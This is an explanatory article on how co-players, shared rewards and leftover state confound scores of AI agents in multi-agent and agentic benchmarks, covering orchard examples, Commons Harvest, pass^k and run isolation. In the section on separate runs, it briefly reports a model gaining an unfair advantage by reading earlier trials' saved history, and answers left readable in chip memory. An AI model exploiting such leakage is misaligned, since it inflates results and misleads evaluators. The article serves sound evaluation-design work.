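# Confounding in multi-agent evaluation: how agents that share a session change each other's scores

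## What an agent's score means when other agents are present

Confounding in multi-agent evaluation is the mistake of crediting an AI agent with a result that came partly from the other agents in the test. Researchers now test many agents together. Programs play games against one another, simulated robots share a warehouse, and language models bargain and vote in the same conversation. Each participant gets a score, but unlike an exam mark, which depends mostly on one candidate's answers, this score depends on how all the participants behaved.

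### Agents, policies and returns

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them: a hand-written script, a neural network trained on millions of games, or a language model that reads a description of the situation and replies with its next move. The agent's policy is its rule of behaviour. Given what the agent has observed and done so far, the policy assigns a probability to each action open to it. A session, which many papers call an episode, is one run of the environment from start to scoring. Along the way the environment pays out rewards, numbers that the designer has attached to events, and the agent's return is the total it has collected by the end. (Many papers count later rewards at a discount, which changes nothing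 in the argument here.)

The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a hundred robots fetching goods in a warehouse. Each robot might observe its own position, load and current order, and it can turn, drive and pick up items. The designer can reward each robot for the orders it completes itself, or reward all of them whenever any robot completes one.

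When a robot works alone in a warehouse, its return depends on its policy, the environment and luck. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, defines a single-agent environment as one where only that agent's actions influence how the state changes. Over enough sessions the luck averages out, so the average return measures how well that policy performs in that warehouse.

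Add more robots and the model becomes what theorists call a Markov game. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, give a version suited to evaluation. The game has N players. At each step every player gets a partial view of the state and chooses an action. The next state depends on the current state and on all N actions together, and so does the reward that each player receives. Now put a policy in every seat, p_1 in the first, p_2 in the second and so on up to p_N. The individual return of player i is

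R_i(p_1, ..., p_N) = the expected total reward of player i when all N players follow these policies.

"Expected" means averaged over chance events in the environment and the players' random choices. The bracket is the important part because player i's return depends on every policy in the session, not just p_i.

The other agents' policies can affect player i's score in several ways. Another robot's action can change player i's reward immediately. It can also change the state, for example by emptying a shelf, and so change what player i can earn later. And it can change what player i sees, so that player i may act differently even though its policy is the same. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that "the best policy" is no longer a simple idea, because a policy that earns the most beside one set of agents may earn little beside another.

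Some games have no single-player version. In *Agent Island* (2026), a benchmark for language models, a model's result is determined by other models' votes. Seven randomly selected AI players confer, make their pitches and vote one another out over five rounds, and then the eliminated players choose the winner from those who remain.

### Three kinds of co-player

The focal agent is the agent whose performance an evaluator wants to measure, and a co-player is any other agent in the same session. For the focal agent, co-players are part of the environment. Leibo and colleagues show that once the co-players' policies are fixed, one can average over their actions and fold them into the rules, which gives an equivalent game with fewer players. Changing the co-players therefore changes the test. Whether the same test can be run twice depends on the kind of co-players used.

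A scripted co-player follows rules that a person wrote. Anyone with the code can run it again years later, and with the same random seed it will respond to the same events with the same moves.

A trained and frozen co-player uses a policy that it learned before its developer stopped the training and saved the result. It is as repeatable as a script as long as the saved copy survives, though nobody can read its rules directly. With either kind of co-player, a rerun reproduces the probability of each outcome but not necessarily the outcome itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, notes that runs from exactly the same state can end differently, so evaluators need to repeat them.

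A co-player that is still learning causes more trouble, because its policy changes between sessions, partly in response to what the focal agent does. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that, for a learner, "the learning target moves" if the others adapt too. How fast it moves varies, and the survey distinguishes opponents that keep one strategy from those that drift and those that switch abruptly. This also affects measurement, because the environment that one agent faces keeps shifting when the others' policies change, even if the underlying environment stays the same (*Reinforcement Learning*, 2024, an overview of the field). An evaluator who averages a hundred sessions against a learning co-player has therefore averaged a hundred slightly different tests. To repeat the measurement, the evaluator would have to reset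 the co-player to its starting point and replay the whole series, and even then a different focal agent would teach it different things.

A frozen policy can still respond to other agents, because its actions can depend on the history of the session. For example, a fixed script that cooperates until someone betrays it will treat a focal agent that betrays it very differently from one that cooperates. A language model with fixed weights likewise reacts to everything the others have written in the session, and it starts afresh once someone clears the text. If it carries notes from one session to the next, it counts as a learning agent for purposes of repeatability.

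### Interference and confounding

Statisticians met this problem long before anyone tested AI agents in groups, and they separate two things that evaluators sometimes run together.

Interference means that one participant's presence or behaviour changes another's outcome. *Interference and Sensitivity Analysis* (2015) restates David Cox's classic 1958 definition, which says there is no interference between units if the observation on one unit does not depend on which treatments the others receive. Vaccination is the standard example of interference, since one person's chance of infection depends on whether the neighbours have had the vaccine. For agents, a unit is a seat in the session and its treatment is the policy that occupies it. Interference is then present whenever putting a different policy in seat j changes R_i.

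The closest human parallel is probably the classroom. Ogburn and VanderWeele (2014), in *Causal Diagrams for Interference*, use the term "allocational interference" for cases where the treatment is sorting people into groups whose members then affect one another. A pupil can distract a classmate, motivate her, or take up the teacher's attention. Agents that an evaluator sorts into sessions can also distract or motivate each other, and they can compete for a limited supply of reward as pupils do for the teacher's attention.

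Interference between agents is a property of the environment and the agents in it, not an error. A simulated warehouse where robots never got in each other's way would be a poor model of a real one.

Confounding is an error, and it needs a comparison before it can arise. More, Bampidis and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, define a confounder as a factor associated with both the exposure and the outcome, which produces a spurious association between the two. In an agent evaluation the exposure is which agent sits in the focal seat, the outcome is its return, and the confounder is the company it kept. Suppose an evaluator tests agent A beside co-players c and agent B beside different co-players d, then reports the difference as A's advantage. One can split that difference in two:

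R(A, c) − R(B, d) = [R(A, c) − R(B, c)] + [R(B, c) − R(B, d)]

The first bracket compares the agents when the same other agents are present, and the second keeps the agent fixed and changes which other agents are present. Ogburn and VanderWeele give the same decomposition for human subjects and call the first part the "unit-level effect" and the second the "spillover effect". An evaluator who attributes the whole difference in scores to the agents' skill is mistakenly including the spillover effect.

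Co-players confound a comparison only when they affect the return and also differ between the agents compared. The second bracket in the formula is zero without interference, and it is also zero when the co-players are identical, because c and d are then the same.

Agents are often scored against different opponents. Matchmaking systems pair strong players with strong opponents, and competitions change their entrants from year to year. *AI Evaluation* (2014) asked how to compare two contests with different opponents, given that their results "are relative to the opponents".

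Running more sessions does not remove the problem. As sessions accumulate, the average of A's returns beside c converges to R(A, c), and the average of B's returns beside d converges to R(B, d). The second bracket is a difference between two expected values, so it stays the same size however many sessions are run. In general, as More and colleagues describe it, systematic error is the kind that would remain "even in an infinitely large study". If anything, a large sample makes matters worse, because it puts a narrow margin of error around the wrong quantity.

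Evaluators can remove confounding by giving every agent the same co-players, or by drawing co-players at random from one pool so that no agent gets easier company on average. Random assignment does the same for patients in a clinical trial. Interference remains, so the scores are still relative to that pool. The choice of pool matters a good deal. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) warns that anyone can easily manipulate an agent's measured performance in games such as chess or Go by adjusting the population of opponents. Even in a fair comparison, the ranking may depend on the co-player, so agent A may correctly score above agent B alongside co-player c and below it alongside co-player d.

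Research on cooperative agents names two common choices of test partners. Self-play evaluation tests an agent with copies of itself or with the partners it trained with. Cross-play, a term from Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, tests it with agents from separate training runs.

Self-play and cross-play scores can differ widely, because agents that train together often settle on private conventions that outsiders do not share. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual calculation. The researcher pairs every trained agent with itself and every other in a square grid, averages the diagonal to get the self-play score and the remaining cells to get the cross-play score, and treats a large gap as a sign that the agents rely on such conventions. A comparison of two self-play scores has the structure of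 the formula above, since A's companions are copies of A and B's are copies of B. It is a sound way to compare two teams, but its design makes it confounded as a comparison of how A and B would do with the same companions.

### Four quantities that share a name

An evaluator who has dealt with confounding must still decide which quantity to report, because at least four are called an agent's score.

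| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Solo score | The agent's return in a session that it has to itself |
| Score beside named co-players | The agent's own return in a shared session, with the co-players stated |
| Contribution to the group's total | Everyone's returns added up with the agent present, minus the same sum without it |
| Effect on the others | The co-players' returns added up with the agent present, minus the same sum without it |

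An agent's contribution is the difference between the group's total return with the agent and without it. "Without it" can mean leaving the agent's seat empty or filling it with a default agent, and the choice affects the result. If the seat is left empty and each agent receives its own rewards, the agent's contribution equals its own return plus its effect on the other agents' returns. An agent that only takes rewards its co-players would have collected anyway can therefore score well while contributing nothing.

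The opposite case occurs in Clean Up, one of the games that Leibo and colleagues use. Players earn reward by harvesting berries, but the berries grow poorly if nobody cleans the river. A player that spends the session cleaning harvests fewer berries but may raise the group's total more than anyone else.

Each quantity is also of limited use in some settings. A solo score doesn't exist for a voting game like the one in *Agent Island*. In a zero-sum game, the total is zero whoever plays, so an agent's contribution to the total doesn't reflect its skill. When all agents receive a common reward, their individual returns are identical and don't show which agents did the work. A score beside named co-players is available in any shared session, but an agent has a separate score for each possible set of co-players.

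An agent's effect on the others tends to get the least attention. Leibo and colleagues propose it as a secondary measure, arguing that harm to co-players in a test may indicate how the trained agents would affect people.

### Which of these is the agent's performance?

All four quantities are valid measurements, and an evaluator with enough computing time could report them all. But people who write research papers, compile leaderboards or decide which agent to buy usually want a single figure for each agent, and evaluators disagree about what it should be. Their answers fall into five groups.

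- An agent's performance is what it achieves alone, where no other agent can add to its return or take from it.
- An agent's performance is its average return beside a background population, a set of co-players that the evaluator chooses and holds fixed for every agent tested.
- An agent's performance is its standing in the whole field of entrants, worked out from their results against one another.
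- An agent's performance is what it adds to the group, measured by comparing the group's total with the agent and without it.
- Performance belongs to the session as a whole, so the evaluator should score the group and count each session as one observation.

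## How shared and limited rewards change a score

One agent's score can depend on the others even when every agent behaves exactly as it would alone. This happens when agents draw their rewards from one limited supply, or when the designer pools the rewards and gives every agent the same amount. An invented orchard with simple numbers shows both effects.

### An orchard with sixty apples

The orchard has 60 apples and a session lasts 20 minutes. Agent A picks 3 apples a minute, B picks 2 and C picks 1. Each apple is worth one point to the agent that picks it. The agents never get in each other's way, so each keeps the same speed whoever else is there. Nothing is random, so a single session gives the exact score.

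| Who is in the orchard | Trees bare after | A scores | B scores | C scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 20 minutes | 60 | | |
| B alone | 20 apples left over | | 40 | |
| C alone | 40 apples left over | | | 20 |
| B and C | 20 minutes | | 40 | 20 |
| A and C | 15 minutes | 45 | | 15 |
| A and B | 12 minutes | 36 | 24 | |
| A, B and C | 10 minutes | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The solo scores are proportional to the agents' speeds. When all three pick together, they clear 6 apples a minute, so the trees are bare after 10 minutes and each agent scores half of what it scored alone, even though it picks just as well as before.

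B scores 40 beside C but only 24 beside A. If an evaluator tested B in the three-way session and C by itself, both would score 20, although B is twice as fast. The decomposition in the previous section explains the tie. C would score 12 in B's place, beside A and another copy of C, so B is 8 points better than C when both are tested beside the same agents. But C scores 8 points more alone than it does beside those agents, which cancels B's advantage. If B were tested beside two copies of A instead, it would score 15 and appear worse than C.

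Self-play doesn't distinguish A, B and C, because three copies of any one agent divide the 60 apples equally and score 20 each. The copies of A finish in under seven minutes and the copies of C need all twenty, but the score doesn't reflect the difference in speed.

Comparing agents within one session is safer. In the three-way session the scores are still in the ratio 3 to 2 to 1, so an evaluator who only wants to rank these three agents gets the right order.

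### When rivalry begins

Write v_i for agent i's picking speed, V for the combined speed of everyone in the session, T for its length and S for the supply. With unlimited apples the group would pick V × T of them. If that is no more than S, each agent gets its solo score. If it is more, the supply lasts only S/V minutes. Both cases fit in one line:

R_i = v_i × min(T, S/V)

Rivalry therefore begins when V × T exceeds S, which in this orchard means a combined speed above 3 apples a minute. The number of agents alone doesn't determine whether this happens. Three copies of C pick exactly 3 apples a minute between them, and each scores 20, as it would alone. Two agents, A and C, together pick 4 a minute, and each loses a quarter of its solo score.

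So fixing the number of co-players does not fix the amount of competition if their quality varies. Suppose C's developer releases an update that makes C pick three times as fast as before. B's score in a session with C then falls from 40 to 24, even though B hasn't changed.

A limited supply can also hide a difference between agents when they are scored alone. A new agent D that picks 4 apples a minute scores 60 alone, the same as A, because both run out of apples to pick. Their scores differ when each shares a session with B, with D scoring 40 and A scoring 36.

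The same arithmetic applies when agents draw on one budget of money or computing time, or even compete for a single slot. Ben-Gal and Tong (2026), in *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, study systems in which several language models answer the same question and a router, a program that chooses among them, sends one answer to the user. Suppose two agents both answer correctly and the router picks the first 80% of the time. If only the chosen agent gets the reward, the first averages 0.8 and the second 0.2. Either would have earned 1 with no rival. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that an agent trained on such a reward learns partly to take selections away from its rivals, and that the resulting bias equals the reward it displaces from them.

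### Supplies that regrow

In the orchard, competition divides a fixed supply. When the supply regrows, the agents also affect how much there is to divide.

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, built the game behind Commons Harvest, which is now a standard test. Apples grow in patches on a grid. At each step, the chance that an empty spot grows a new apple depends on how many apples remain within two squares of it: 10% with more than four, 5% with three or four, 1% with one or two, and zero with none. A patch that agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the session ends.

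A lone agent learned to leave enough apples for regrowth, but a group of independent learners at first did not, because an agent that takes one more apple keeps all of it while the lost regrowth is spread over everyone. For about 900 training sessions the group did well, mostly because its members were still bad at harvesting. As they got better at it, each agent's return fell, and at the low point they were collecting less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

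The agents could fire a beam that removed another player for 25 steps, and they learned to use it once apples were scarce. This left fewer agents active at any moment, so the stock recovered and total returns rose slightly above their original level. Perolat and colleagues conclude that individual returns can't describe what happens in such a system. They add four measures of the group: its total return, how equally the agents share it, how late in the session they collect their apples, and how rarely they remove one another.

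Their lone agent worked on a smaller map than the group, so the two results aren't a controlled comparison. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, come closer to one. They began training with a single player in Commons Harvest and added players one at a time up to seven, repeating the procedure five times. The total reward was highest with one player. It stayed high in all five repetitions with two to four players and collapsed with five to seven, when the agents quickly ate all the apples. A member of the seven-player group therefore scores well below a seventh of the lone agent's return. The agents kept learning as the group grew, so this result combines the effects of competition for apples and a change in behaviour.

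Adding players sometimes raises the total reward. It rose with the number of players in Externality Mushrooms, another game that Willis and colleagues used, where eating mushrooms makes more of them grow. It also rose in Clean Up, the game with the polluted river, but there the researchers had scaled apple growth to the number of players, which accounts for much of the rise.

Some agents can also keep others away from the supply. Suppose that C, the slowest picker in the orchard, fences off 20 apples for itself. C then scores 20 no matter who else is picking. A and B divide the other 40 apples and score 24 and 16, so C outscores B, the second-fastest picker.

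Perolat and colleagues saw something similar when they gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent guarded a small territory, harvested it sustainably and earned more than the other eleven, who stripped the rest of the map. They later gave all twelve agents the beam and put walls around parts of the map. Where a region had a single entrance, the agent that first learned to keep others out took most of the rewards for a long time. On one map, where some regions were richer than others, the other agents never caught up. On maps with more entrances or no walls, learning first brought no advantage. All twelve agents had the same abilities, so a large gap in returns was partly due to which agent happened to learn first and how the map was laid out.

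One experiment by Perolat and colleagues suggests that evaluators can't, in general, correct for the other agents in a session by adding a fixed number of points, because the same change in the mix of agents can raise some scores and lower others. The researchers filled sessions with different mixtures of agents that used the beam and agents that didn't. Late in training, once more than five non-users were present, replacing one more user with a non-user raised the returns of the remaining users and lowered those of the non-users.

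### Pooled rewards

Now suppose the three agents in the orchard pool their apples and divide them equally, so each scores 20. In this orchard the pooled score is useless for comparing agents, because any three agents would clear the trees within the session and get 20 each.

A larger orchard with 200 apples shows the effect of pooling without competition for apples. The apples don't run out, so A picks 60, B picks 40 and C picks 20, whoever they are paired with. If paired agents pool their apples and split them equally, A and C score 40 each, while A and B score 50 each. An evaluator who compared A's score with C to B's score with A would conclude that B is the better picker. A fast companion raises B's score under pooling, but lowered it in the small orchard when each agent kept its own apples.

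Pooling also makes any one agent's skill harder to detect. With N agents, the pooled score is

P = (R_1 + R_2 + ... + R_N) / N

If one agent improves its own return by d and leaves the others' returns unchanged, P rises by only d/N, because each agent's return has a weight of 1/N in its own score. The noise shrinks more slowly. If every agent's return varies independently from session to session with standard deviation σ, P has standard deviation σ/√N. The improvement relative to the noise is then d/(σ√N), which shrinks as the team grows. To detect the improvement equally well, an evaluator needs N times as many sessions as with individual returns. If 100 sessions are enough with individual returns, a team of nine needs 900. When noise affects the whole team at once, as a bad harvest would, it doesn't average out across agents, and the number of sessions needed grows with N squared.

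A learning agent has the same difficulty as the evaluator, because it must work out from the reward which of its own actions were good. In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) approximate the variance of an agent's learning signal in a group of N agents as one part from its own random choices plus N − 1 equal parts, one from each other agent's choices. In a simple game where agents choose among congested resources and share the cost, they measured a variance of 8.9 with five agents and about 5,700 with 1,500 agents.

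Ben-Gal and Tong describe a shared reward as carrying "every other agent's luck" into each agent's training. In teams of language models solving school mathematics problems, they compared it with a signal that subtracts an estimate of what the team would have earned without the agent. For one of the roles they measured, the signal's noise before training was 0.41 times that of the shared reward in a team of three, 0.15 times in a team of six and 0.09 times in a team of nine. With three agents, the reduced noise brought no measurable benefit in training. With nine, agents trained on the less noisy signal outperformed matched copies trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. The noise from sharing a reward therefore seems to hinder training more in large teams than in small ones.

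### Free riders and lazy agents

If C stops picking in the small orchard with pooled apples, A and B clear the trees in 12 minutes, and all three agents still score 20. If B stops too, A picks all 60 apples by itself, and each agent still scores 20 even though two of them are doing nothing.

In the larger orchard, C does lower its own score by idling. Without its 20 apples, the pile shrinks from 120 to 100 and everyone's score drops from 40 to about 33. C bears only a third of the loss it causes, and in a team of N it would bear 1/N. If picking takes effort or fuel worth more than about 7 points to C, it does better by idling, which is called free riding.

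Agents can become idle under a pooled reward even when effort carries no penalty. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017) called this the "lazy agent" problem in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*. They illustrate it with a two-player football team rewarded for each goal. Once one player becomes the better scorer, the team usually does worse when the other shoots, so the weaker player learns to stop shooting and never gets the practice it needs to improve. They found the problem when training both agents as if they were a single large agent.

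Training the two separately on the team's reward had another drawback. Each agent saw only a small window of the map, so it often received a reward for something its partner had done out of sight, and it could not tell that reward from one it had earned. Across seven two-player tasks, agents did much better when the network learned to divide the team's expected reward between them. Even this method produced a lazy agent in one hard task, until the researchers made both agents share network weights.

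One of those tasks, Checkers, also shows why a designer might want to pool rewards. One player earns the team 10 points for each apple it eats and loses 10 for each lemon, while the other earns or loses only 1. A wall of lemons blocks the way to the apples. The second player helps the team most by eating the lemons in the way and leaving the apples to its partner. If each player kept its own points, the second player would finish with a negative score for doing this.

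### Comparing individual and shared rewards

*Feedback Attribution and Representation Geometry* (2026) compares how two training rewards affect the resulting agents in SMACv2, a combat game in which five allied units fight five enemies controlled by the game's built-in AI. All five allies used one policy. In one condition, each ally received a share of the reward in proportion to the damage it had done, and in the other, every ally received the team average. The researchers also varied whether a unit could see its own type. They trained each of the four combinations three times from different random starting points and tested each resulting team in 32 battles.

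| Could a unit see its own type? | Win rate, individual reward | Win rate, shared reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.48 ± 0.18 | 0.39 ± 0.07 |
| No | 0.39 ± 0.02 | 0.24 ± 0.07 |

Individual rewards did better in both comparisons. The difference in the first row could easily be chance, since each cell has only three training runs and one has a spread of 0.18. The second row is better evidence, though it still comes from only six runs.

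The same researchers trained agents for Tribal Village, a larger game with 48 agents. The best policy trained with individual rewards earned 73.8% of a scripted player's return, while the best policy trained with a shared reward earned 58.4%. Both policies won 84.4% of their 64 test games, so an evaluator who counted only wins would miss the difference between them.

Pooled rewards have also produced good results. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained organisations of up to nine language-model agents, each made up of a chief executive and the specialists it hires, on a single collective reward, without estimating any agent's contribution. During training, the organisations' average score on 16 benchmarks rose from 46.3% to 51.8%. The largest organisations beat a single agent on 12 of the 16 benchmarks, and their average score across all 16 was 3.6 percentage points higher.

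This conflicts less with the lazy-agent finding than it might seem to. All of the agents in *Avalon-M1* are copies of one model, so whatever one learns the others learn too, and there is no weaker learner to discourage. Weight sharing also fixed the lazy-agent problem in the experiment by Sunehag and colleagues. The scores that Zarov and colleagues report are for whole organisations, so they are good evidence that pooled rewards can train a team, but they don't show how well any one specialist did its job.

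### A gift that nobody sees

Pooled rewards are hardest to learn from when the helpful action is invisible to the agent it helps. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards) studies this with a small task in which two agents move about a grid, each with its own locked door, but share a single key. An agent gets 0.5 for opening its door, and each agent gets a further 1.0 if both doors are opened. For that to happen, the first agent must put the key down after using it. The second agent sees only the nine squares around itself, so it can't tell whether its partner left the key there or nobody had touched it.

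Agents in this game have no reason to be selfish, since an agent that has opened its door no longer needs the key. Nine learning algorithms still failed, including several that other researchers had designed to work out which agents deserve credit for a team's reward. Malenfant and Richards trained each algorithm ten times, with 32 copies of the game running in parallel for 10,000 sessions. After training, agents using any of the algorithms opened both doors less often than agents that acted at random. Most of the methods built for teams had learned to drop the key less often than random agents did.

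Three of the algorithms still earned more total reward than the random agents, because they kept opening individual doors. Someone looking only at returns would conclude that they had learned something useful, even though they had got worse at succeeding jointly.

Telling the agents whether they held the key and whether their door was open didn't help. But when each agent was told which action it had just taken, agents using a plain policy-gradient method, which makes an action more likely when the reward that follows is higher than expected, learned to open both doors far more often than chance. Their success varied a great deal, and the more elaborate team methods that the researchers retested still failed.

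An agent's score in this task may also be a poor measure of its conduct. An agent that opens its door and leaves the key for its partner scores 1.5 if the partner can use it and 0.5 if the partner is incompetent. An agent that opens its door and keeps the key also scores 0.5. An agent whose partner never lets go of the key scores zero, however skilled it is.

### Mixing an agent's own reward with the others'

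Between individual and pooled rewards there is a range of mixtures. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, a 2023 paper, defines a scheme called reward exchange. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others, so that agent i ends up with

R'_i = s × R_i + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (the sum of the others' rewards)

With s = 1, agents keep everything they earn, and with s = 1/n, rewards are fully pooled. In the three-way session in the small orchard, A, B and C picked 30, 20 and 10. If each keeps half and the other half is split equally between the other two, their scores become 22.5, 20 and 17.5. The order is still right, but A's lead over C shrinks from 20 points to 5.

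An evaluator who knows s and has all the mixed scores can recover each agent's own harvest. The exchange doesn't change the total, so the mixed scores still add up to 60. In this example, each mixed score is a quarter of the agent's own harvest plus a quarter of that total, so subtracting 15 from A's 22.5 and multiplying by 4 gives its 30 apples. This is impossible only under full pooling, where every agent gets the same score. However, the recovered 30 is what A picked alongside B and C, and A would have picked 60 alone.

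Researchers usually mix rewards to change what agents learn. Suppose each of n players can keep a coin or put it in a common fund, which multiplies it by k and divides the result equally among the players. A player that contributes gives up 1 and gets back k/n, so it loses whenever k is less than n. Under reward exchange, it gives up only s, the part of the coin it would have kept, and still gets k/n. With five players and k = 3, contributing leaves a player better off as long as s is below 0.6. Willis and colleagues look for the same threshold in games that are too complicated to solve analytically. They train selfish agents first, then lower s in steps until the group's total reward is about as high as the best they observe.

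Other mixtures add to an agent's reward without reducing any other agent's. In some of the methods compared in *MAS-OPD* (2026), each role in a team of language models receives the team's reward plus a local reward for its own output, both between 0 and 1. A role can then earn a full point for good work on a failed project or for poor work on a successful one.

A mixed reward may raise the group's total and still leave its members very unequal. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, trained groups of five agents in Clean Up with several kinds of mixed reward. The most productive groups added the other agents' average earnings to each agent's own reward, and collected 1,530 apples per session. In these groups, the two agents with the lowest returns did 96% of the cleaning, and the poorest agent ate no apples. Other groups learned instead from a penalty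 for earning more or less than the other agents, whose rewards each agent estimated from what it saw them do. In those groups, every agent did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples, but the total was about 12% lower.

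## Measuring each agent alone

The most direct way to stop co-players from distorting an agent's score is to test the agent alone. In the small orchard, an update to C could lower B's score in a shared session, but it can't change B's solo score.

### The case for solo runs

To repeat a solo test, an evaluator needs the agent, the task and the environment. Repeating a shared test also requires the same version of every co-player, which may be impossible if a company has withdrawn one of them.

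A repeated test still won't give the same number each time. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three language models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They combined each model with two scaffolds, the programs that let a model use tools, and ran every set-up ten times. The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. More runs reduce this noise. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation by Bjarnason et al. that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs and a 1-point improvement about 36.

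When an agent runs alone in a session, its result is attributable to the system under test, which includes both the model and the scaffold. The model Devstral-2, for example, solved 63.5% of the problems with one scaffold and 34.9% with the other.

Solo scores from different years are comparable as long as the test stays the same, and a benchmark's maintainers can say when it changes. Terminal-Bench, which sets agents technical tasks on a computer's command line, does this through its version numbers. If the first number changes, evaluators must run the agents again. If the second changes, they need only regrade the saved results, and if the third changes, old scores remain valid. Version 4.0 removed eight tasks, two of them because every current model solved them in all five attempts. Such tasks no longer separate good agents from better ones, just as A and the faster D got the same solo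 score in the small orchard. Maintainers therefore have to keep changing a solo test, but they can rerun an old agent on the new version without finding its old opponents.

### Independent trials and pass^k

Most agent benchmarks treat each solo run as a separate trial. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a checklist drawn up after a study of 17 widely used benchmarks. One item requires evaluators to clear all old data before a new task starts, so that the tasks are independent. Two trials are independent when the outcome of one doesn't change the probability of success in the other.

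A measure called pass^k depends on this assumption. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer-service agents, which need to be reliable as well as capable. It is the chance that k independent trials of the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p each time, then for that task

pass^k = p × p × ... × p (k times) = p^k

An agent that succeeds 75% of the time therefore has about a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row. Since nobody knows p exactly, evaluators run the task n times, count the c successes, and work out what share of all possible sets of k runs contains only successes:

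estimated pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 7 successes in 10 runs and k = 3, 35 of the 120 possible sets contain only successes, which gives 29%. The benchmark's figure is the average over its tasks.

In the retail part of τ-bench, GPT-4o solved about 61% of tasks on a single trial but only about 25% on all eight of eight trials. In one set-up tested by Bjarnason and colleagues, the agent solved 34.4% of problems on a single try and 15.5% on all five of five tries. If every problem had been equally hard for the agent, the second figure would have been about 0.5%. Much of its score therefore came from problems it solved nearly every time. This measure, pass^k, is still in use. For example, *CAST* (2026), which trains tool-using agents, defines it over independently sampled runs.

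Suppose an evaluator runs the 75% agent three times without clearing its files. If the first run succeeds, the later runs find the solution and copy it. If the first run fails, they build on its broken attempt and fail too. Each run still has a 75% chance of success, so the average score doesn't reveal the problem. But the chance that all three succeed has risen to 75%, while a customer who starts afresh each time would still get 42%.

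State left over from earlier runs can also lower an agent's score. Suppose the task is to buy something with a single-use voucher, and all the runs use one shop account. An agent that would succeed every time with a fresh account succeeds once and then fails, so its pass^3 drops from 100% to zero. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026) point out in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?* that the formula still produces a number in such cases, but it is no longer the probability that k independent trials all succeed.

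### How separate runs meet

Evaluators usually do hundreds of solo runs, often many at once, and these runs can interfere with one another much as agents in a shared session do. The interfering agent may be another copy of the one being tested.

The most obvious route is through files left by earlier runs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes Claude gaining an unfair advantage by reading the saved change history of previous trials. Leftovers can also remain in places that an ordinary clean-up misses. Zhu and colleagues cite KernelBench, a benchmark for writing code for graphics chips, which left the correct answers in the chip's memory, where an agent's program could read them.

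Agents can also affect each other's scores through shared online services and accounts. WebArena is a benchmark in which agents use working copies of websites. To keep its WebArena runs separate, *AMBER* (2026), a method for training web agents, gave each run its own copy of any site the task could alter and let runs share the other sites. It reused a slot on a machine only after destroying the previous run's copies. No task altered more than two sites, so eight separate runs fitted on one machine.

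Giving each agent its own copy of the environment takes storage and time. *ShopGym* (2026) reports that one full copy of WebArena takes about 60 gigabytes and needs extensive database restoration between runs, while one of its own simulated shops takes about 600 megabytes.

### When a run is over, and when it is separate

Casheekar and Tangirala show that waiting for each run to finish and then cleaning up combines two requirements that can hold or fail independently. The first, outcome finality, means that nothing still under way can change the result the evaluator has recorded. The second, cross-unit separation, means that one run can't change another's starting conditions or outcome.

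An agent might book a seat through an airline system that accepts the request at once but enters the booking a minute later. An evaluator who scores the run immediately would see no booking and record a failure. Waiting a minute fixes the score, but the seat will already be taken in the next run if it uses the same database. Giving each run its own database prevents this, but scoring the first run immediately would still give the wrong result.

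Casheekar and Tangirala tested both requirements in a small artificial system. They replayed a fixed series of agent actions, with no model involved, so only the evaluator's procedure could change the result. The actions sent a service a request to save a value, and the service saved it after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 trials at each delay.

The test of finality varied only when the agent was scored. Scoring when the agent stopped gave 50 successes out of 200, all in the trials with no delay. Scoring after the service finished gave 200 out of 200.

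The test for separation replayed pairs of runs. Run A sent a request to save its value. Run B then started with its own value in place and succeeded if that value was still there at scoring.

| Procedure | Pairs in which run A changed run B |
|---|---|
| Both runs use the same stored value | 150 of 200 |
| Each run stores its value under a separate name | 0 of 200 |
| Evaluator resets the service and checks it before B starts | 0 of 200 |
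| Run A saves nothing | 0 of 200 |
| Run B goes before run A | 0 of 200 |

Storing values under separate names, called namespacing, lets runs use one service without touching each other's data. The reset worked because the researchers waited for A's request to finish, then restored B's starting value and checked it. If they had reset the service before that request finished, A's late value could have overwritten B's.

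Casheekar and Tangirala built the exposure into the system, so the 150 affected pairs don't indicate how often runs interfere in real benchmarks. All pairs with a delay were affected, and only those, because without a delay B's starting value replaced A's. Three of the four delays were above zero, which fixed the share of affected pairs at three quarters. The experiment shows that the mechanism works and that either remedy blocks it.

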